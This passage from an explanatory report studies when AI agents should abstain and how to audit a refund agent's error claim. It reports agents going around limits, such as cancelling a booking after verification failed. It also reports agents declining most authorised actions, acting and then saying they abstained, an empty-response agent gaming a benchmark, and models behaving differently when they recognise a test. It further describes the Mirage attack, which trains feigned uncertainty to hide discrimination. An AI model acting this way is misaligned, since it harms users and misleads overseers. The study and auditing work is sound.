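| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness was small partly because several models that rarely quit became slightly more helpful. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 points and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Average helpfulness under the standard prompt was also only about 1 out of 3, which limited how far it could fall.

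Bonagiri and colleagues deliberately made every scenario risky. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of them with almost no downside, but the study did not measure how often the same instruction would make it quit ordinary tasks. *AgentAbstain* measured this for three other models, using a strict instruction to check each request and stop if anything was wrong.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Pairs passed |
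|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% → 84.7% | 44.0% → 75.1% | 40.1% → 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% → 87.6% | 43.0% → 67.0% | 36.9% → 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% → 56.4% | 79.0% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 51.2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from those above because of how the researchers handled failed runs. The instruction helped the two models that abstained too rarely and hurt the one that was already cautious. The gains somewhat overstate the instruction's benefit, because whoever wrote it knew the benchmark's eight categories. A milder sentence, written as if the writer didn't know them, raised Gemini 3 Flash to 55.6%.

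The best score in the main comparison was 59.5%. Gemini 3 Flash beat that with the strict instruction, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 64.1% with different agent software. Since the prompt and software can change the score, a shop should test the model with the ones it will actually use.

### Does scoring teach agents to proceed?

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents keep going when they should stop because developers reward completed tasks. They call this "compliance bias" and trace it through three stages. People who rate responses during training tend to prefer confident ones that complete the task. Benchmarks then give no credit for a justified pause, and companies track completion rates once the agent is in use.

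In one part of AgentBench, the grader looks only at the final state of a database, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked it. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, extra checks count against a limit on steps. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite an observation from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating agents, that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

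This is the agent version of the incentive to guess in question-answering tests. It gives developers who optimise for these scores a reason to discourage pausing, but it is unclear how much of agents' behaviour this explains. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's own tests, with a prompt that told agents to work efficiently and not delay, Llama 3.1 8B completed 91.7% of authorised actions, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 29.2%. The researchers describe these results as two forms of compliance bias, but rewarding completion doesn't obviously explain why a model would decline most of the actions a user has approved.

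### A check before each tool call

Their proposed remedy, "informed abstention", pauses an agent when a specific condition for the next action isn't met. There are three such gaps, each with its own response:

- If required information is missing, the agent asks for it.
- If the agent can't confirm the current state of a system, it makes one limited check and hands over if that fails.
- If the user hasn't approved a consequential action, the agent states exactly what it will do and asks for approval.

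Suppose a manager writes "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" at a company with two employees named Sarah. The guard blocks the payment and reports that the employee number and the reason are missing. It records each block so the company can see why the agent stopped.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared agents with this guard, agents given only instructions, and agents with no abstention policy. Each cell in the table gives the share of the 120 hazardous actions blocked, then the share of the 24 authorised actions completed.

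| Model | No abstention policy | Instructions only | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

With the guard, 9% to 12.5% of hazardous actions still went unblocked, depending on the model. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in these cases the agent stopped before calling a tool. The guard then had nothing to block, so these cases did not necessarily cause harm, but they also left no record.

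The comparison with instructions alone isn't entirely fair because the guarded agents' prompt had an extra sentence telling them to go ahead if the user had already confirmed the action. That sentence addresses the repeated requests for confirmation that caused GPT-4o's 4.2% result, so it may explain some of the model's recovery to 91.7%.

The case for a guard is stronger when the condition for acting can be written as a rule. In one *AgentAbstain* task, the agent could cancel a booking only if a verification tool succeeded, and that tool always failed. Of the seven models that annotators compared, two stopped: GPT-5, which tried four times before refusing to cancel, and GPT-5.2. The other five cancelled the booking, including Claude Opus 4.7, which checked the customer's account with a different tool instead, and GPT-5.5, which went ahead after five errors. A guard that required a successful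 verification would have stopped all five.

Other cases depend on the model's judgement. A guard that checks for missing fields and approval would not detect that two location records contradict each other, and it has no action to block when the user only wants a report. It might not have prevented the flight cancellation either, because the user had asked to cancel and might well have approved it again unless the approval request explained that the new booking was impossible.

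### Evidence on newer models

Most of the figures above describe models released before mid-2026, so they can't establish how well later models abstain. The newest models in *AgentAbstain* are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newest in the guard study are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the newest in the quitting study are GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with a search tool that could refuse to return results. On questions where the tool was supposed to refuse, the model abstained between 0% and 2.7% of the time on one dataset and between 2.7% and 4.7% on another, depending on how the tool decided when to refuse. With a tool that never refused, the rates were 0.4% and 2.0%. The tool's refusals did little to make this model abstain, though low abstention isn't necessarily an error, because the model may know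 an answer without searching.

The same model declined far more often in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of choices between risky options. It refused 70% of calls in scenarios about AI and 33% in scenarios about people, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused none. The refusals came from a safety filter that appeared to be reacting to the wording. They are refusals in the sense used here, not signs that the model recognised the limits of its knowledge, so a test that counted every declined request as caution would misclassify them.

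Two other benchmarks cover newer models and situations closer to a refund agent's work. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite should ask before acting. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) covers 13 models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. It scores complete runs instead of ending at the first refusal, so it also measures how often an agent fails after refusing.

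### From a benchmark score to a particular shop

Even a current *AgentAbstain* score for the exact model a shop uses would not put an upper bound on that shop's error rate, because the benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of the shop's tickets. Half of the tasks were designed to call for abstention. The share of such tickets in a real shop may be much lower, and that would change which model is better.

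The two leading models have nearly the same paired score, but which one's errors cost less depends on the share of tasks that call for abstention. Suppose the models performed as well on refund tickets as on the benchmark, and that a failure to stop cost $40 and a failure on an ordinary ticket cost $4 because staff had to handle it. If 5% of 1,000 tickets called for abstention, Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors would cost about $1,050 and Claude Opus 4.7's about $1,310. If 20% did, Gemini's errors would cost about $3,070 and Claude's about $2,430.

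An agent's overall score also depends on how often each reason for stopping appears in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.7% of pairs with a missing tool but only 33.3% of those with an ambiguous request. A shop whose customers often write unclear messages would see a much higher failure rate than the overall rate in the test.

A single successful run is also weak evidence that an agent will stop next time. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 three times on the same tasks, its result changed between runs on 16.2% of the tasks where it should have abstained. Kimi K2.5's result changed on 37.3%, even with its randomness setting at zero. Overall scores moved by only about three percentage points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

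*AgentAbstain* also leaves out planted instructions, conversations with several turns, and systems that change while the agent is working. It therefore doesn't cover a fraudster who rewords a request until the agent pays. A confidence interval around the benchmark score applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, so the shop needs labelled cases from its own tickets to bound its error rate.

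## Auditing an abstention claim

Suppose a vendor tells the shop that its refund agent "acts wrongly less than 1% of the time and otherwise abstains", and the shop hires an outside auditor to check. The auditor needs the shop's own tickets, the logs of the agent's tool calls, and people who can tell whether a decision was right.

### Step 1: Restate the claim

"1% of the time" could refer to several rates. Suppose that in a month with 1,000 tickets, the agent decides 800 tickets and takes 6,000 actions, including 300 payments. It gets nine tickets wrong, through one wrong action each, and six of those actions are payments.

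| Denominator | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All actions | 0.15% |
| All tickets received | 0.9% |
| Tickets decided | 1.1% |
| Payments | 2% |

The vendor's claim is true for the first two denominators and false for the other two. The auditor should use tickets decided as the denominator (selective risk), because the words "otherwise abstains" imply that the 1% applies to the tickets the agent decides.

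The claim must also define what counts as a wrong decision, and the definition should include failures that the final answer doesn't reveal. If 0.5% of decisions are visibly wrong and another 1% look right although the agent never verified the customer, the failure rate is 1.5%.

A version the auditor can test might read: "Of the tickets that version 7 of the agent pays or denies, fewer than 1% have the wrong outcome, customer or amount, or lack a required check. The agent decides at least 70% of tickets. Each statement holds with 95% confidence for tickets like those of October and November, as long as the agent and the refund policy stay the same."

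### Step 2: Check the data behind the claim

The auditor should ask for the calibration tickets themselves, with their dates, and search the training data and the prompt for copies of them. Tickets that predate the last refund policy change may have labels that are now wrong.

The logs should record which model, prompt, tools and threshold produced each decision. These details are easy to get wrong when the model runs on another company's servers. Şenol and colleagues began with 21 routes to models through providers' interfaces, but only 15 completed the test after checks on identity and eligibility. They left another out of the main analysis because the provider had cut many responses short. They also excluded technical failures from the scores. That is reasonable for a quiz, but if an agent's connection fails after it has paid the wrong customer, the auditor should count the error.

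A new version of an agent needs new evidence even if it seems better. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu) forecasts the quality scores of 50 agents using a method that widened its uncertainty intervals by 35% after new releases, then narrowed them again.

If the vendor's data fail these checks, the auditor can still test the claim on a fresh sample.

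### Step 3: Plan the sample

Under the binomial bound, an auditor needs 299 independent decisions without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is at most 0.1%. Each error in the sample raises the number of decisions needed.

| Errors in the sample | Decisions needed for a 1% limit | Decisions needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
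| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

One error in 299 decisions gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the error rate. The auditor can't then pass the agent by checking another 174 decisions and finding no errors. Under that two-stage rule, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%. The auditor therefore has to fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance, or use a sequential test like those in step 6.

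A larger sample also makes a good agent more likely to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 0.3% has a 41% chance of making no errors in 299 decisions, but about an 80% chance of making at most three in 773.

The steps within a ticket are not independent. Suppose the auditor checks 300 steps, 12 from each of 25 tickets, and finds no errors. If errors on the same ticket have a correlation of ρ, the 300 steps count as 300/(1 + 11ρ) independent cases under a standard formula from survey statistics. With ρ at 0.5, that is about 46 cases, which support a limit of only about 6%. With ρ at 1, it is 25 cases and a limit of 11%.

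The auditor can avoid this problem by giving each ticket a single verdict and counting tickets. Tickets can also be related, as when one fraudster files 40 claims, so the auditor should draw them at random from the whole period rather than from a single week.

Rare, expensive decisions need their own sample. If 4% of decisions are refunds over $500, a random sample of 299 decisions will contain about 12 of them. Even if the audit finds no errors in those 12, it can only support an upper limit of 22% on their error rate. A random sample would need about 7,500 decisions to include 299 such refunds, so it is better to sample them separately. If the shop has issued only 90 of them, the best possible limit is about 3.3%. In that case, the shop could have a guard send every large refund to staff.

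### Step 4: Check the labels

At ten minutes per ticket, 773 tickets take about 129 hours to label, so it is tempting to have a language model judge them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes bias the result. In terms of errors, their formula is:

share flagged = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

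The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right decisions that it flags. Suppose these are 70% and 2%. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, the judge flags about 2.7% of its decisions, and a good agent appears to fail. A lenient judge can instead understate the error rate. If it catches 40% of errors and raises no false alarms, it flags only 0.8% of the decisions of an agent that is wrong 2% of the time.

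To correct this, people label a random subsample that the judge also grades. The auditor uses it to estimate the judge's two rates, then solves the formula for the error rate:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (2.68% − 2%)/(70% − 2%), or 1%. The two rates are themselves estimates, so Lee and colleagues' confidence interval allows for sampling error in both the large set and the subsample.

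Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same idea for a pass-or-fail test in *Noisy but Valid*. They calculate the share the judge would flag if an agent were exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin for sampling error. Suppose the auditor has 20,000 labels from the judge and 1,000 from people, who found ten errors.

| Judge | Share flagged at a 1% error rate | Pass mark | Share flagged for a perfect agent |
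|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, 2% false alarms | 2.68% | 1.9% | 2% |
| Catches 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 1.00% | 0.75% | 0.1% |

With the first judge, even a perfect agent would usually fail. The auditor would do better to use the 1,000 human labels alone, which allow the agent to pass with up to four errors. The second judge helps, since its pass mark corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7%, though the margin relies on a normal approximation that is rough with only ten errors. Judges are more useful for looser limits, such as the 25% limit on the failure rate in the paper's main illustration.

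The judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate must be measured on decisions by the agent under audit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scores judges by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using one set of rates for two models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The auditor therefore needs new human labels after each update to the agent.

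A judge can also abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is unsure and passes any cases it is still unsure about to people. Calibration limits its error rate on the cases it does judge. For this audit, the limit would have to be well below 1%, or the judge's errors could outnumber the agent's.

The auditor also has to work out which tickets the agent decided. Some agents act and then report that they abstained, so the auditor should match the payment provider's records to the tickets. If money moved, the agent made a decision, even if its last message was a question. If the agent told a customer that a refund was on its way but no payment exists, that is an error.

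### Step 5: Look for abstention that misleads

An agent can meet an error limit by declining everything difficult. If a fifth of tickets are damage claims, an agent with an 80% answer rate could be answering every other ticket and none of the damage claims, which take staff the longest. The auditor should report the answer rate for each type of request. Any benchmark used in the audit should have paired tasks like those in *AgentAbstain*, because an agent can score well on some tests by doing nothing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, higher than GPT-4o.

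Abstention can also hide discrimination. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. A regulator might notice if the lender rejected them, so it labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow review that many will abandon.

An attack called Mirage makes it technically easy for a lender to have its model abstain on a targeted group of applicants. The lender trains the model normally on everyone else. For the targeted group, it trains the model to spread its probabilities almost evenly, with slightly more on the right answer. With two possible answers, the model might give the right one 60% and the other 40%. It still favors the right answer, but its confidence is below the threshold, so it abstains.

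In a test on credit data, the attack targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

The attack is detectable in the model's calibration. If the model is right about 94% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, its confidence is far too low. Confidential Guardian checks for such gaps without requiring the company to reveal its model. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement about secret data is true without disclosing the data.

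1. The company commits to a model cryptographically, so that it can't swap in another one later in the audit.
2. The auditor supplies a reference set of labelled cases.
3. The company proves that the confidence scores it reports for these cases came from the committed model.
4. The proof sorts the cases into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a public limit.

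The check takes few resources for small models. Checking the credit model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 MB of communication per case on a laptop. For a medium-sized image network, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 GB per case, so 1,000 cases would take almost four days. Checking a language model with billions of parameters would require far more time and communication.

The reference set must include enough people from the targeted group, because the check can't detect a gap in cases missing from the set. A milder attack is also harder to detect, though it is less useful to the lender. Poor calibration can have innocent causes, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish dishonesty. The proof covers only the committed model, and the lender would have to show separately that it uses the same model for real customers.

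An auditor with access to the refund agent can run a simpler version of this check. The agent proposes a decision on every ticket it hands over, and staff label a sample of these proposals as right or wrong. If the proposals for one group of customers are nearly always right but have low confidence, the vendor should explain why.

### Behaviour in a test and in use

An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Invented tickets are often tidier than real ones, with a single planted problem and a customer who never writes back. A model that recognises the signs might be more careful because it expects someone to grade it, or less careful because no real money is at stake.

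Models can often tell test transcripts from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of both, and the models separated them with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

Researchers agree less about how much this changes behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested refused more often and got inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found such remarks had little effect on behaviour. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

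The auditor can largely avoid this problem by sampling real tickets after the agent has finished with them. If some invented tickets are necessary, the auditor should compare how the agent handles them with how it handles similar real ones. An agent that hands over 35% of the invented tickets and 20% of the real ones may be reacting to the test.

### Step 6: Monitor after release

An audit covers a past period, so the shop has to keep checking. If it runs an ordinary test each week with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing has changed. A sequential test, such as the betting alarm that Opoku and Banahene use during a run, avoids this problem.

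A version for the shop keeps a running score that starts at 1. Staff check a random sample of decisions as they come in. Each wrong decision multiplies the score by 5, and each right one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the agent's error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that raising the alarm when the score reaches 20 gives at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses the inequality for a similar purpose.

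If the error rate is 5% from the start, this test raises the alarm after 70 to 110 checked decisions on average. It may never detect a rise to 2%, because the score still tends to shrink at that rate. To catch smaller rises, the shop would need a smaller multiplier for errors and more checked decisions. A long run of correct decisions also pushes the score close to zero, which delays any later alarm.

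*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a method that compares the live error rate with the original one. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the live rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. It therefore ignores harmless changes, such as a rush of gift returns that the agent handles well. The method also works when labels arrive late, such as when customers take weeks to complain.

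If conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent rise in errors. Suppose the agent is wrong on 1% of its first 10,000 decisions and 5% of later ones. The average takes another 3,333 decisions to reach 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any one of the tests does. This detects recent changes sooner, but it will occasionally raise false alarms, and the shop can control only the average time between them.

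A model judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to label most cases and people to label a few, then subtracts the judge's average error. Suppose the judge flags 2.7% of all decisions as wrong. In the subsample that people also label, it flags 3.0%, but people find only 1.2% wrong. The judge's estimate is therefore 1.8 percentage points too high in the subsample, and subtracting that from 2.7% gives a corrected estimate of 0.9%. The limit on false alarms holds no matter how inaccurate the judge is, but an inaccurate judge saves little human labeling.

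*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) monitors selective risk directly and certifies after every round that the failure rate among released answers is below the limit. The method needs an automatic verifier to identify failures and does not yet extend to judges that make mistakes.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an agent's run is succeeding. *CURA* (2026) tested alarms for agents that operate computers. With the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, only 42.3% of failed runs set off the alarm. A version that stayed valid under continuous checking gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures.

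The shop can also watch for signs of drift that need no labels, such as changes in the answer rate, the spread of confidence scores or how often staff overrule the agent's proposals. With 1,000 tickets a week and an answer rate of 78%, chance alone rarely moves the weekly rate by more than about 2.6 percentage points.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt, tool or refund policy | Suspend the claim, recalibrate and draw a new audit sample |
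| Answer rate or confidence scores well outside their usual range | Label a batch of recent tickets at once |
| New product type, or a season missing from the sample | Send these tickets to staff until enough labelled cases exist |
| Sequential test raises the alarm | Withdraw the claim and send more tickets to staff while looking for the cause |
| A payment that the guard should have blocked | Stop all payments by the agent until someone has fixed the guard |

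### A completed audit record

The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence covers all of it, and supported with limits if the evidence covers only part of it. Otherwise it is unsupported, which doesn't mean it is false. For example, 100 decisions without an error support an upper bound of only 3% on the agent's error rate, even if the true rate is far lower.

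| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Original claim | The agent "acts wrongly less than 1% of the time and otherwise abstains" |
| Claim tested | Fewer than 1% of the tickets that version 7 pays or denies end with the wrong outcome, customer or amount, or without a required check; it decides at least 70% of tickets |
| Population | 6,000 tickets from October and November |
| Calibration data | 2,000 tickets from August and September, with no copies in the training data; same model, prompt, tools and policy |
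| Tool logs | Money moved on six tickets that the agent reported as handed over; the auditor counted these as decisions before drawing the sample |
| Sample | 773 decided tickets, drawn at random, with a limit of three errors set in advance |
| Labels | Two members of staff read the full log of each ticket, and a third settled disagreements; no model judge |
| Errors | Two, for an upper bound of 0.81% at 95% confidence |
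| Refunds over $500 | 31 in the sample and no errors, for an upper bound of 9.2% |
| Answer rate | 78%, with a lower bound of 77% |
| Abstention by group | The agent handed over 48% of Spanish-language tickets and 20% of the rest. In a sample of 100 handed-over Spanish-language tickets, 94 of its proposals were right, at an average confidence of 62%. For the other tickets, 65 of 100 were right, at 64%. |
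| Test awareness | Low concern, because the sample consists of real tickets that the agent had already finished |
| Monitoring | Staff check 50 random decisions a week with a sequential test |
| Expiry | 31 December, before the January returns, or any earlier change to the agent or the refund policy |
| Verdict | **Supported with limits.** The error rate among decided tickets is below 1% for this version and period. The evidence does not support a 1% limit for refunds over $500, which should go to staff. The vendor must also explain the agent's low confidence on Spanish-language tickets before it can present those handovers as caution. |
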